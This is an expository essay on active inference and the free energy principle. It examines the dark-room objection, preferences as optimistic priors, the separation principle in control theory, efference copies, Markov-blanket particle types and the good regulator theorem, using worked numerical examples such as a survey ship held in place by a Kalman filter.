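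Good planning needs another correction. Millidge and colleagues describe an active inference agent as asking which actions it would most probably have taken, given that it achieved its goals. Taken literally, this is a poor way to choose. Someone who became a millionaire overnight very probably bought a lottery ticket, but that is no reason to buy one. An agent that reasons this way assumes it will be lucky. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* adds a planning correction, first proposed by Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues in 2024, which penalises plans that depend on luck. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), from October, uses the epistemic priors and still needs this correction.

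Nuijten and colleagues tested the corrections in a task where an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The uncorrected version succeeded in 4 of 100 runs, while the version with the planning correction and the version with the epistemic priors each succeeded in 89. Curiosity gave no advantage over the planning correction because the key and the door come into view as the agent moves around.

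So the same-quantity reading is right that perception and planning can both be written as minimising a single quantity. But planning requires additions that a system works well without if it only infers the causes of its observations.

### The dark room

The best-known objection to the theory is that an organism trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because hardly anything would happen there to surprise it. People and animals don't live like this.

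In 2012 Thornton, Friston and Clark debated the problem as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, gave the example of going to a football match and finding the players running around the edge of the pitch. He could reduce his surprise by deciding that it was an athletics meeting, but only if he already had a suitable idea of what one is like. He argued that this posed a dilemma for the theory. If organisms can adopt whatever interpretation makes their behaviour unsurprising, the theory is true by definition. If surprise is measured by how often raw sensations occur, the theory predicts that every organism will seek out the dark room.

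Friston replied that surprise is always relative to a model. Suppose a dark, silent afternoon has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under a person's model and 9 in 10 under a cave animal's. The surprisal is 6.9 for the person and 0.1 for the animal, so only the person has a reason to leave, even though the room is equally monotonous for both. Friston accepted that this was a tautology and compared it to natural selection, in which organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the dark-room problem a misapprehension on the same grounds, and adds that the relevant expectations may come from natural selection or from learning.

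The reply shows that the theory does not predict a life in the dark, but it explains leaving the dark by an expectation of leaving instead of a desire to leave. Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, worried that the theory was "a little bit too accommodating", because it fits so many ways of life. Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone took this worry further in 2020, objecting that the reply merely redefines what counts as surprising. On this account, if people donate to charity, they must have expected to, and the same goes for anything else they do. The objection seems right unless we can find out what an organism expects other than by watching what it does.

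Colin Klein argued in 2018 that purely predictive accounts cannot explain motivation. In his view, the available solutions either conflict with the evidence or require computations that no brain could carry out. He thought the free energy principle might avoid this problem, but only as an idealised model that is not literally true of real organisms.

Defenders also appeal to curiosity. An organism that has to keep surprisal low over a lifetime should learn about its surroundings, so it should leave the room even if that means more surprise for a while. This reply leads to testable predictions about when animals explore, but it relies on the information term that Millidge and colleagues say is an addition, and it explains only part of the behaviour. An agent with curiosity and flat preferences would leave the room to look around. Once it had learned everything it could, it would have no reason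 to prefer a restaurant to the dark room, even if it was starving. *The Problems with Prediction* sensibly treats the dark room as several problems, and separates explaining exploration from specifying where the organism should end up.

### A model in which things go well

Preferences therefore have to explain most goal-directed behaviour, and they are an unusual kind of prior. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, call them an "optimism bias" because the agent's model treats the outcomes it prefers as more likely, which makes the actions that lead to them more plausible. Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2023), in *Neural representation in active inference*, give the example of an animal under the midday sun. It would fare badly if it predicted sunburn and dehydration, while a more successful animal predicts a steady 37 degrees and goes to find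 shade. They say that such priors work like set points, unlike the usual kind, which hold knowledge about the environment.

In active inference, an agent's model describes a world in which the agent gets what it wants. An animal that expects to get sunburned may well have a more accurate model of the sun's effect on it than one that expects to stay comfortable.

The two-arm maze shows how preferences differ from forecasts. If the agent enters an arm, it forecasts a 50 per cent chance each of finding the prize and finding the arm empty. This forecast has to be right for the agent to plan well. Its preferences assign 55 per cent to having the prize and 10 per cent to an empty arm, but these figures are not estimates of anything in the maze. If the agent found a hundred empty arms in a row, its forecast of finding a prize should fall towards zero, but its preferences should stay the same.

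Champion and colleagues point out that the literature uses the same symbol, P(o), for the probability that the agent's model gives to an observation and for the agent's preference for it, which makes them easy to confuse. The probability changes as the agent learns, but the preference usually doesn't, so they use separate distributions, a forecast and a target. Millidge and colleagues also favour keeping an unbiased model alongside the one biased towards preferred observations, since an agent with only the biased model would struggle to predict the effects of its actions.

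In *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld argue that active inference is incompatible with Helmholtz's picture of a brain that tests hypotheses. A scientist should give up a hypothesis that the evidence contradicts, but an organism with preferences changes the evidence. They argue that the organism is at most like a crooked scientist, who decides on the result and then makes it happen.

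Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) limit the point in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* by distinguishing three cases. A system that cannot change what it senses minimises free energy by finding the most likely causes. A system that can act but has no preferences also tests hypotheses, so Helmholtz's picture fits it. Only a system that also has preferences is a crooked scientist. Someone in a shower that is too hot already knows the most likely cause of her sensations, and she reaches for the tap because she does not expect to be scalded.

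In their simulations, preferences and curiosity worked together. An agent had to cross a grid of 64 squares, some open and some closed, and could tell which kind a square was only by standing on it. On its first trial it went straight to the goal, then explored the nearby squares instead of staying. By the third trial it had found the shortest open route but still explored a little, and from the fourth it kept to the route. In some simulations, walking on a square also made it more likely to be open, just as people who cut across a lawn eventually make a path. In those cases, the agent's expectation of an open route helped to create one, so its model became accurate partly because the world had changed to fit it.

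### Does an accurate model contain goals?

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, trace the dark-room paradox to the old assumption that agents should have accurate models of the world. Active inference agents move around because their models are inaccurate in a useful way. This raises the question of whether a model fitted only for accuracy would have any useful inaccuracy of this kind.

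An experiment in *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference* (Çatal, Verbelen and colleagues, 2020) suggests that minimising variational free energy does not by itself give a model a goal. The experiment used the mountain-car problem, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Three small neural networks learned to model the car from the records of a driver that pressed left or right at random. They received only the driver's actions and a noisy reading of the car's position, and were trained only to minimise variational free energy. The resulting model could predict where the car would go, but nothing in its training favoured the top of the hill over the bottom of the valley.

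Çatal and colleagues then supplied the goal. They drove the car to the top by hand and centred the agent's preferences on the model's estimate of the state the car had reached. They could have used the same world model for an agent with a different goal, such as parking in the valley. They also had to set how much weight the agent gave to reaching the top compared with avoiding uncertainty. With one setting, the agent drove straight at the hill, which worked only if the car started fast enough, and with another it backed up first.

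A defender might reply that an accurate model of a successful organism already contains its goals. Healthy people's body temperature is nearly always close to 37°C, so a model fitted to their temperatures would predict 37°C without anyone adding a preference for it. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues reason similarly. They start with the states in which an animal is usually found, then say that occupying those states is enough for it to be well adapted.

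The two kinds of model agree while things go well but differ when something goes wrong. If a hiker's body temperature has been 35°C for hours and is still falling, an accurate model predicts that she will get colder. Her body must keep predicting 37°C despite this evidence, or she will stop shivering. A preference in active inference is therefore a prior that learning does not change, whereas fitting a model for accuracy could change it.

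If a system cannot act, training it to predict accurately works against any preferences built into its predictions. Suppose it rains on half of all days, at random. A forecaster who always gives rain a 50 per cent chance has an average surprisal of 0.69. A forecaster who wants rain and always gives it a 90 per cent chance averages 1.20, so training that rewards low surprisal will push her forecast back towards 50 per cent. But if she gets an aircraft that can make it rain every day, her 90 per cent forecast will average 0.11, which is lower than an accurate forecaster can achieve without changing the weather.

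## Can estimating the world be separated from controlling it?

A forecaster who predicts rain partly because she wants it has mixed a goal into an estimate. According to the no-division reading, every working system mixes the two in a similar way, so none can be divided into a part that perceives and a part that acts. Philosophers have mostly argued about this in general terms, but the question can be stated exactly in control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering things such as ships and aircraft.

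### The classical sandwich

The no-division reading opposes a view that the philosopher Susan Hurley called the "classical sandwich", in which perception and action are the slices of bread and thinking is the filling. The senses deliver information, thinking turns it into a plan, and the muscles carry out the plan. Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) firmly separated perception from thinking. In Fodor's account, perception is a set of modules that work only on their own kind of information, so what people believe or want cannot change what they perceive.

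Hurley (2001), in *Perception and Action*, says the traditional view assumes that causation runs mainly from perception to action and that each is merely a means to the other. Noë (2006), in *Precis of Action in Perception*, compares a mere means to carrying a camera to a viewpoint. Carrying the camera there makes the photograph possible, but how it got there does not affect the quality of the picture.

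Hurley rejects both assumptions. On her view, perception and action depend on the same circular processes, so each may be more than a means to the other. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* describes a stronger view inspired by her work, on which perception, agency and deliberation are essentially related parts of a single package. Engineering cannot settle whether that is true of people, but it can show whether a loop by itself makes its parts inseparable.

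### Maps and control systems

Ramstead and colleagues argue for inseparability from the later active inference models. In these models, an agent infers which hidden states to expect under each policy, scores the policies, and takes an action from one that scores well. They regard estimating the state of the world as one step in this procedure, and the generative model as a control system.

Their opponents, among them the philosophers Paweł Gładziejewski, Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy, think the generative model is more like a map. A map resembles the place it depicts, which is why travellers can use it to find their way. They can also study it without going anywhere, and it can be wrong. Kiefer and Hohwy describe how a brain might acquire something similar. Sensory signals travel up the hierarchy and predictions travel down, and the brain uses errors to adjust both until it can reliably map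 sensations to their causes and back again. If the model is like a map in these ways, it should be fairly easy to separate from action.

Ramstead and colleagues reply that the map theorists have confused two probability distributions, the organism's current belief about the causes of its sensations and its generative model. They say that the brain's internal states encode the belief, but that no brain state encodes the generative model, because the organism's behaviour as a whole realises it. For example, a body that keeps returning to 37 degrees behaves as if it expected to be at that temperature. They add that there is often nothing in the world for the model to depict. A hand gesture, for instance, does not exist until the organism makes it.

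But they also concede that the internal states resemble the world in a way the organism exploits, provided that action creates and maintains the resemblance. This makes the belief the map instead of the generative model, and it's not clear that this differs much from their opponents' view. Something can also be used for control and still be a map, as sailors' charts are. The example of the hand works for gestures, but a cold front has its structure whether or not anyone acts on it.

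Ramstead and colleagues also appeal to the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. It holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If so, controlling something requires modelling it. Ramstead and colleagues state the theorem as if it also meant that anything that models a system regulates it, but a forecaster can have an excellent model of the atmosphere without any means of changing the weather.

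Estimation may well be a step in choosing an action. It is harder to say whether someone could design the estimation step without knowing what the action is meant to achieve.

### A ship that has to stay in place

A survey ship has to stay above one spot on the seabed. For simplicity, suppose it can only drift east or west. Every minute the waves push it at random, with a variance of 1, and a satellite receiver gives its position with a random error, also with a variance of 1:

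next position = position + thrust + push from the waves

reading = position + receiver error.

Position is in metres east of the spot, and thrust is in the metres it moves the ship. The owners want to keep the average of

position² + c × thrust²

as low as possible, where c is the cost of effort. To begin with, c is 1.

The best estimator for this problem is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It predicts the ship's position from the last estimate and the thrust, then moves part of the way towards the new reading:

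new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction).

The estimator gain, K, depends on how uncertain the prediction is. If the prediction has variance P, a reading reduces the variance to P/(P + 1), and the waves then add 1. Once the variance settles, P = P/(P + 1) + 1, which gives P = 1.618. K is P/(P + 1), or 0.618.

The best controller sets the thrust to −L × estimate, where L is the controller gain. L depends on S, the total present and future penalty per square metre of the ship's squared distance from the spot. S satisfies S = 1 + cS/(S + c), and L = S/(S + c). When c is 1, S is 1.618 and L is 0.618, the same numbers as for the estimator.

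Suppose the estimate is 2 metres east. The controller moves the ship 1.24 metres west, so the estimator predicts a position of 0.76 metres east. If the receiver then reads 1.76 metres east, the new estimate is 1.38 metres east, and the controller next moves the ship 0.85 metres west.

If fuel becomes more expensive and c rises to 4, S rises to 2.56 and the controller gain falls to 0.39. The ship then uses less fuel but has larger displacements. The estimator gain stays at 0.618 because c does not appear in its equation. A worse receiver, with an error variance of 4, lowers the estimator gain and leaves the controller gain unchanged.

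| Variance of receiver error | Cost of effort | Estimator gain | Controller gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.618 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.618 |

One engineer could therefore design the estimator without knowing the price of fuel, and another could design the controller without knowing how good the receiver was. Together, their designs would be the best possible for the whole ship, a result known as the *separation principle*.

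The principle is not obvious, because the ship's thrust affects its later readings, which in turn affect its later thrust. This is the loop that seems to make perception and action inseparable. Tryphon Georgiou and Anders Lindquist, in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011), attribute the subject's technical difficulty to this loop and complain that some early proofs used invalid shortcuts to get around it.

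The loop does no harm here because the thrust cancels out of the error in the predicted position. The ship's true position changes by the thrust plus the push from the waves, while its predicted position changes by the thrust alone, so the difference between them changes only by the push from the waves. However the ship steers, its position is equally uncertain after each reading, with a variance of 0.618.

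The ship perceives in active inference's sense, since it infers the cause of its readings, and it also acts. It can be divided into a part that perceives and a part that acts. The no-division reading is therefore false as a claim about every working system, though it could still be true of organisms.

### Five conditions

Baltieri and Buckley (2018), in *The modularity of action and perception revisited using control theory*, use the separation principle to argue that it is true of them. They begin with a point against their own side. Many opponents of the classical sandwich think that fast feedback from the environment is enough to refute it. But the standard models of motor control have such feedback and still consist of an estimator joined to a controller. Something more than a loop is needed, and Baltieri and Buckley look for it in the conditions behind the separation principle:

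1. The system and its sensors are linear, so that doubling a cause doubles its effect.
2. The random disturbances and sensor errors follow a bell curve.
3. The estimator has the correct variances for both.
4. The cost is quadratic, like the squared distance and squared thrust of the ship.
5. The estimator has access to every input that affects the system, including the controller's commands.

The ship meets all five, but an animal probably doesn't. Muscles and limbs are far from linear, for example, and it is unclear how an animal would keep track of the variance of everything that might disturb it.

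Baltieri and Buckley call these conditions necessary as well as sufficient. This seems too strong, because other researchers have extended the principle to new systems. Georgiou and Lindquist prove a version for a much wider class of random disturbances than those that follow a bell curve. *A Separation Principle for Conditional Mean-Field Type Linear Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2025) extends it to systems whose behaviour depends on both averages and individual states. The best controller is still the one for a fully visible system, with an estimate in place of the true state.

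More importantly, the principle guarantees only that, under certain conditions, nobody can improve on designing the two parts separately. When a condition fails, a joint design might do better, but the system can still be divided. If the ship's engine responded in a slightly nonlinear way, the owners could still install the same estimator and controller, and would perhaps use a little more fuel. Baltieri and Buckley accept this for most of the conditions, but not for the requirement that the estimator receive the controller's commands. They say that a system might be "approximately" separable if it is approximately linear.

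### Copies of motor commands

When someone looks 10 degrees to the right, the image on her retina shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction, yet the room appears to stay still. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the visual system receives a copy of the command to the eye muscles, now usually called an *efference copy*, and uses it to predict the shift and cancel it. Only an unpredicted shift then looks like movement in the world. This would explain the old observation that the whole scene seems to jump to one side when people whose eyes cannot move try to look that way.

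The ship's estimator uses a copy of the command in the same way. Without that copy, it would assume the ship had stayed 2 metres east. The reading of 1.76 would then look like a small error, and the new estimate would be 1.85 instead of 1.38.

In active inference, according to Baltieri and Buckley, reflexes turn the brain's predictions into movement, and the part of the brain that estimates the state of the world receives no copy of the resulting motor signals. They argue that such a copy "is either present or not, with no room for approximation". Since active inference leaves it out, they conclude that perception and action are inseparable in this framework.

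They are right that losing the copy matters more than a slight curve in the engine's response. Without the copy, the ship's estimator could still calculate the thrust as −L times its own estimate, but it would need the value of L, which depends on the penalty for using fuel. If the owners raised that penalty from 1 to 4 without updating the estimator, it would calculate a thrust of 1.24 metres when the engine was delivering only 0.78. Anyone who changed the ship's goal would therefore have to change its estimator as well. Perception does depend on purpose in this case, which may be the best argument from control theory for the enactive view.

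A copy may not have to be either present or absent, since it can also be noisy. If the reported thrust has a random error with a variance of 0.5, the estimator can treat the error as slightly rougher seas. Its gain rises from 0.618 to 0.69, and its design still does not depend on the price of fuel.

The evidence on eye movements also suggests that the separation is a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015), the brain estimates where the eye is pointing partly from the efference copy and partly from signals in the eye muscles, and gives the copy about 2.4 times as much weight. If an experimenter shifts the scene during an eye movement, people fail to notice shifts of up to 30 per cent of the movement's size, which would be odd if the brain were subtracting an exact copy. When the shift is just too small to notice,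 the object a person is attending to can seem to jiggle against a still background, which a single correction for the whole image could not produce.

These findings count against the idea that the brain cancels the shift exactly, but not against the copy itself, since two rival accounts of why the room appears to stay still both include it. In one, the visual system finds a few landmarks again after the eye lands, and the copy helps to track the direction of gaze. In the other, the copy prompts neurons to update the locations of a few important objects, and some neurons do begin responding to their new part of the scene just before the eye moves. Baltieri and Buckley acknowledge that signals have long been known to run from motor to sensory areas. The dispute is about what those signals carry. A prediction of how a movement will feel may contain much of the information that a copy of the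 command would, so a brain that works by active inference could have something close to a copy, even if the theory calls it a prediction.

### The block and the unexpected force

In their 2019 simulations, Baltieri and Buckley compared the two designs. They gave one version of the frictionless block a Kalman filter and a separate controller that penalized effort four times as heavily as being off target. Like the active inference version, it reached its target in all five runs, but its estimates were accurate throughout.

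They then applied an outside force that neither version had in its model. The block with separate parts slowed down but ended up away from the target, and its estimates became inaccurate too. The active inference block stayed on target.

A steady current has the same effect on the survey ship. If it pushes the ship one metre east every minute and the estimator has no information about it, the ship settles on average 2.2 metres east of its spot, while the estimate settles at 1.6 metres. The controller produces enough thrust to balance the current only when the estimate is 1.6 metres, so the ship never returns to its spot.

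The active inference block avoids this because its action rule sets how fast the thrust changes, rather than the thrust itself. The thrust therefore keeps growing as long as an error remains. Engineers call this integral control. Baltieri and Buckley show that their scheme amounts to a PID controller, which is widely used in industry and responds to an error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. They note that bacteria seem to use integral control when they follow chemicals.

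The result is a good reason to use integral control, which is simple and copes with unforeseen forces, but it doesn't show that separating perception from action caused the failure. The separate estimator used a model that wrongly left out any such force. The usual remedy is to treat the unknown current as another hidden state. The estimator then infers the current from the ship's persistent drift, and the controller adds enough thrust to balance it. On average the ship returns to its spot, and the estimator and controller remain separate. Baltieri and Buckley accept that such a design could recover once it had estimated the force, but they expect learning to be slower than integral control.

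The experiment also does not address the question about motor commands, because the block with separate parts had a full copy of its own commands but lacked information about an outside force.

### Agents that do not know what they did

Six years later, *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) provided a more direct test by comparing agents that keep a record of their past actions with agents that have to infer them from their observations. An agent with a record considers only future actions, since it already knows what it did. An agent without one has to consider whole sequences of past and future actions and judge how well each explains the observations so far.

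In the first task, the agents had to learn to reach the left arm of a T-shaped maze in three moves, which allows 64 sequences. Ten agents of each type had 100 attempts. Those with a record all reached the goal consistently from the 33rd attempt, and those without one from the 36th, apart from a few lapses in both groups. The second task was a grid of nine squares, with four moves, 256 sequences and six equally good routes. All the agents with a record succeeded for the first time on the 37th of 180 attempts, and all those without one on the 38th. Both groups then got worse for a while, with success falling below 50 per cent on some attempts, and the agents without a record dropped further. From about the 60th attempt, success stayed mostly above 60 per cent in both groups.

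Doing without a record took much more computation, however. At each step, an agent with a record updates one set of beliefs about its past, while an agent without one updates a set for every sequence it is considering. In the grid, that may mean updating 256 times as many sets.

These results show that an agent can learn simple tasks without a copy of its commands, but the tasks were easier because the agents could always see which square they were on. An agent that sees it has moved one square to the left hardly needs a record of the command to know that it stepped left.

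An agent's goals can affect its estimate of where it is much more when its senses are unreliable. Suppose an agent steps left or right, keeps no record of which, and has a sensor that reports the correct side 80 per cent of the time. It wants to be on the left, so before checking the sensor it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it stepped left. If the sensor then reports "right", the agent should still think there is a 69 per cent chance that it is on the left. An agent that wanted to be on the right would put that chance at 3 per cent after the same report. Both are rational, because what an agent wants is good evidence of what it probably did. If both agents had a reliable record of having stepped left, both would be certain that they were on the left.

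So the no-division reading has some support in agents that keep no record of their actions and cannot see clearly what they have done. How far it applies to active inference is less certain. According to *Active inference for action-unaware agents*, agents with a record have become the most common kind in discrete-time simulations. The paper defends agents without one as more faithful to the theory and more biologically plausible, and says that keeping a record comes close to bringing back the efference copy. It adds that a record lends itself to separating inference about the past from planning for the future, possibly with a different generative model for each. Much current work on active inference therefore uses agents in which estimation and control are easier to separate than the theory's reputation suggests.

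### When an action changes what can be learned

The survey ship cannot improve its estimate by steering, but most animals and many machines can improve theirs by acting. Someone who wants to know what is behind a door can open it. Control theorists say that an action has a *dual effect* when it changes both the state of the world and how uncertain the system will be about that state later.

Suppose the ship gets its position from a beacon instead of a satellite, and the receiver's error has a variance of 1 near the beacon and 4 further away. The variance of the ship's estimate settles at 0.62 if it stays near the beacon and at 1.56 if it stays away. A good controller may now steer towards the beacon before doing anything else. Whether the detour is worthwhile depends on how uncertain the estimate is and how accurate the receiver is in different places, so designing the best controller now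 requires knowledge of the sensors.

*Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (Kreidl, 2025; written in 2002) gives the example of a physician who is unsure what is wrong with a patient. She can order tests and delay treatment, or start treatment now and risk giving it unnecessarily. Her best choice depends on how harmful each mistake would be and how much the tests would tell her. Kreidl works through similar decisions for a machine that an operator can inspect before repairing and for a controller that can adjust the accuracy of its own measurements. In these cases, ordinary methods for minimising a cost function over several steps produce a sensible mixture of gathering information and acting. Minimising expected free energy produces a similar mixture, but does so by treating information as valuable in itself.

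The dual effect is the feature of real life that fits the enactive view best. It explains why an animal's looking and doing are so hard to tell apart, and why a controller that ignores uncertainty will often do badly. But the dependence is one-way. The controller has to take account of the estimator, while the estimator does not need the reasons for the controller's actions as long as it has a record of them.

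### One belief for many goals

The theory of partially observed decision problems makes this precise. In such a problem, an agent has to act without seeing the true state of the world. Its *belief state* is the probability it gives to each possible state, given everything it has done and observed so far. After it takes action *a* and observes *y*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief in each state x′, which is proportional to

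p(y | x′, a) × the sum over x of p(x′ | x, a) × the old belief in x.

The factor p(x′ | x, a) describes how the action changes the world, and p(y | x′, a) gives the likelihood of the observation afterwards. The action appears in both, which allows for the dual effect. Costs, rewards and preferences do not appear at all.

Suppose the physician thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her patient has an infection. She orders a test that comes out positive for 90 per cent of infected people and 10 per cent of others. The result is positive, which raises the chance of infection to 79 per cent. She then gives a drug that cures half of all infections, and the chance falls to about 40 per cent. A colleague who cared much more about the cost of drugs might have acted differently, but should also arrive at 40 per cent from a chart that records the same test and drug. So should a student who reads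 the chart the next day and has never treated anyone.

This works only if the chart is complete. If the physician chose the drug because the patient looked pale, and did not write that down, her choice is a clue to the patient's condition. The student could use that clue only by knowing how the physician makes decisions. Missing information causes the same problem for an agent without a record of its actions.

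Kreidl describes how to divide a controller into two parts. One turns the history of commands and measurements into a belief, and the other turns the belief into a command. This split requires much weaker assumptions than the separation principle. It doesn't depend on linear equations or bell curves, and it remains valid when there is a dual effect. But the second part has to work with the whole belief instead of a single best estimate, which can make the calculation enormous.

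Ramstead and colleagues describe estimation as a moment of policy selection. That description fits this kind of controller, because every new belief feeds into the next decision. But it doesn't follow that the estimator depends on the goal, unless a designer makes one belief serve as both estimate and target, as in the body with a fever.

The enactive view is more plausible when computing power is limited. No animal can track the probability of every possible state of its surroundings. A busy physician considers the illnesses she could treat and ignores the rest. What she can leave out depends on what she is trying to do, so her goals shape her beliefs by determining which questions she has beliefs about. Evolution presumably narrowed the frog's perception in a similar way, since a frog needs to notice small moving things and can ignore much else. An estimator that serves many purposes can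 leave out less. A weather service that supplies farmers, pilots and ski resorts has to model the atmosphere well enough for all of them, but it can do so without knowing which of them will read the forecast.

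## Can a thing that never acts still infer, by the theory's own definitions?

The free energy principle applies to anything with a lasting boundary, including things that cannot act. Its definitions should therefore settle whether inference, in the theory's sense, includes acting.

### Drawing the boundary

The principle starts by sorting everything that can vary into four sets. For a single cell, the *internal states* are the chemistry inside it and the *external states* are its surroundings. Between them lies the *Markov blanket*, which has two parts. The *sensory states* are roughly the cell's surface, and the *active states* are things like the protein filaments underneath that push the surface outwards. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, specify which states can directly change which:

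| States | What can change them directly |
|---|---|
| External | External, sensory and active states |
| Sensory | External, sensory and active states |
| Active | Sensory, active and internal states |
| Internal | Sensory, active and internal states |

The outside and the inside affect each other only through the blanket. If the random disturbances to the four sets are also independent, someone who knows the blanket's whole history can learn nothing more about the outside by looking inside.

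This separation lets an observer read internal states as beliefs. Each blanket history has a most likely internal history and makes some external histories more probable than others. If different blanket histories always lead to different internal ones, the observer can work out the blanket history from the internal history, and from that the probabilities of what is happening outside.

Suppose a sealed box has a sensor on its lid that registers warm or cold, and a chip inside that copies the sensor's reading. The sun is out 90 per cent of the time when the lid is warm and 20 per cent of the time when it is cold. An observer can read "warm" on the chip as a 90 per cent belief in sunshine. If the chip had the same setting in all weathers, the observer could not read it as a belief about the sun.

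The usual version of this argument also assumes that the system has settled into a steady state, roughly a pattern that it maintains over time. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* that theorists assume this without proving it. Friston and colleagues avoid the assumption by working with whole histories instead of momentary states. Critics have other objections to the blanket, and some question whether it puts any inference in the system at all.

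### Four kinds of particle

Friston and colleagues use *particle* for a thing of any size that has such a boundary and whose internal states encode beliefs in this way. They distinguish several kinds of particle.

An *inert* particle has no active states. Examples are the box with the chip and a program that receives weather readings but has no output. Friston and colleagues show that the internal dynamics of an inert particle have the form of a generalised Bayesian filter, a more elaborate relative of the Kalman filter that estimated the survey ship's position. They also identify variational inference, as statisticians use it, with the case in which there are no active states.

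An *active* particle has active states. A molecular motor in a cell is a plausible example, since it pushes on its surroundings while random collisions push it about.

An active particle is *conservative* when such random disturbances to it are negligible. A thermostat is nearly conservative, and Friston and colleagues suggest that perhaps all large objects are too, because the disturbances average out. The active states of a conservative particle look as if they reduce variational free energy, and its behaviour as a whole looks as if it minimises expected free energy.

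A *strange* particle is a conservative particle whose active states do not directly affect its internal states, so it has to infer its own actions from what it senses. The agents in the last section that kept no record of their moves had to do the same. The survey ship did not, because its estimator received a copy of each thrust command.

Friston and colleagues attach "apparent autonomy or agency" specifically to strange particles, which they illustrate with a fish looking for food. On their account, the fish believes that the water happens to carry it along in a way that brings food to its mouth, and its movements make the belief come true, though to an onlooker it is searching. They also simulated a strange particle looking at a picture of a face, which it thought might be upright, inverted or rotated. With its preferences removed, it made eight eye movements, each to the place where it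 expected to learn most.

Every strange particle is conservative and every conservative particle is active, but not every particle is active. By the theory's definition, every particle encodes beliefs about the outside, whether or not it acts. Something that never acts can therefore infer, so the no-spectator reading is false.

### Would anyone know?

However, an outsider can learn about internal states only from their effects, and the internal states of an inert particle have no effects outside it. Friston and colleagues conclude that there is "no way to observe" whether an inert particle minimises free energy, and give the interior of a black hole as an example. They add that claims about what exists or what has a mind can only be about active particles, which they think keeps the free energy principle from implying that everything has a mind.

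This is a fair point about evidence. But suppose two identical computers run the same forecasting program on the same readings, and someone unplugs the screen of one. Nobody can see that computer's forecast, but it still computes the same probability of rain as the other. When someone plugs the screen back in, the forecast is there. It would be odd to say that the program began to infer when the screen came on.

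The qualification would be about existence if "infers" meant only "looks to an observer as if it infers". Friston and colleagues do sometimes write this way, saying that one can only claim that internal dynamics look like inference. But they say this of all particles, so it is no special reason to deny that inert ones infer. Their definition of a particle also doesn't mention an observer, and they provide equations for simulating inert particles.

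They also accept that neuroscientists get past the brain's blanket with imaging and surgery. Strictly speaking, a probe gives the brain a new active state, because internal states now affect something outside, but the probe records activity that was already there.

If we apply the definition strictly, there may be very few inert things. A computer without a screen still gives off heat, and the amount depends slightly on what it is computing. That would make it active, but only in a trivial sense.

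### A storm lamp

A useful predictor has active states in a more important sense, since its forecasts have to reach somebody. A defender of the no-spectator reading could reply that publishing a forecast is already an action. That is true by these definitions, but it gives her reading only limited support.

A hypothetical storm lamp in a harbour has a sensor that detects low pressure on one day in ten. When it does, a circuit inside registers the reading and the lamp comes on. The lamp is an active state. If the parts are reliable enough for random disturbances to be negligible, the device is a conservative particle. The lamp has no direct effect on the circuit, so the device also seems to meet the definition of a strange particle, the kind with apparent agency.

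The device even looks as if it minimises expected free energy. The formula gives 2.3 for lighting the lamp and 0.1 for leaving it dark, which are the surprisals of the two outputs, −ln 0.1 and −ln 0.9. Expected free energy and surprisal are always equal for conservative particles, because the theory takes the readings a particle usually gets as the ones it prefers. Since the lamp is usually dark, the device looks as if it prefers a dark lamp.

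The system would light the lamp on the same days whether doing so saved the ships in the harbour or sank them, whereas an agent would take the effect into account. Friston and colleagues might not object to this example, since they describe a thermostat as having only a weak and possibly trivial sort of sentience. But they sort systems into kinds by which states influence which and by how much noise there is, and we can't tell from either whether a system chooses its outputs for their effects.

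### The good regulator theorem

A different argument for tying models to action comes from control. Millidge and colleagues describe the free energy principle as an extension of the good regulator theorem. Ramstead and colleagues also used this theorem to support their view of the generative model.

The theorem in Conant and Ashby's (1970) *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* is narrower than its reputation. Suppose a gardener keeps a greenhouse mild every day by closing its shutters in sunshine, when it would otherwise get hot, and opening them under cloud, when it would otherwise stay cold. Her actions follow from the weather by a fixed rule, and Conant and Ashby mean no more than this when they call a regulator a model of what it regulates.

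They measure success by the entropy, or unpredictability, of the outcomes. If the gardener sometimes opened the shutters in sunshine and sometimes closed them, with different results, she could make the temperature more predictable by favouring one response. So all of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must have the same result. It can then keep one response for each state and drop the others without doing worse, which leaves a fixed rule.

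Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that the probabilities of the system's states stay the same or change only slowly. It also covers only the simplest optimal regulators. They concede that others need not be models, though they call those "unnecessarily complex". Success means only that the outcome is predictable, so a gardener who reliably froze her plants would count as a good regulator.

A more serious problem is that the rule can be trivial. If closing the shutters kept the greenhouse mild in any weather, the simplest optimal regulator would be a gardener who closed them once and left them closed. Under the rule, she would count as a model of the weather even though she ignored it.

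*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the good regulator theorem with a better notion of a model. It defines a good regulator as one that, given a suitable start, keeps things within acceptable limits indefinitely, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. It shows that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them based on what it senses. The proof covers systems that change in discrete steps without randomness.

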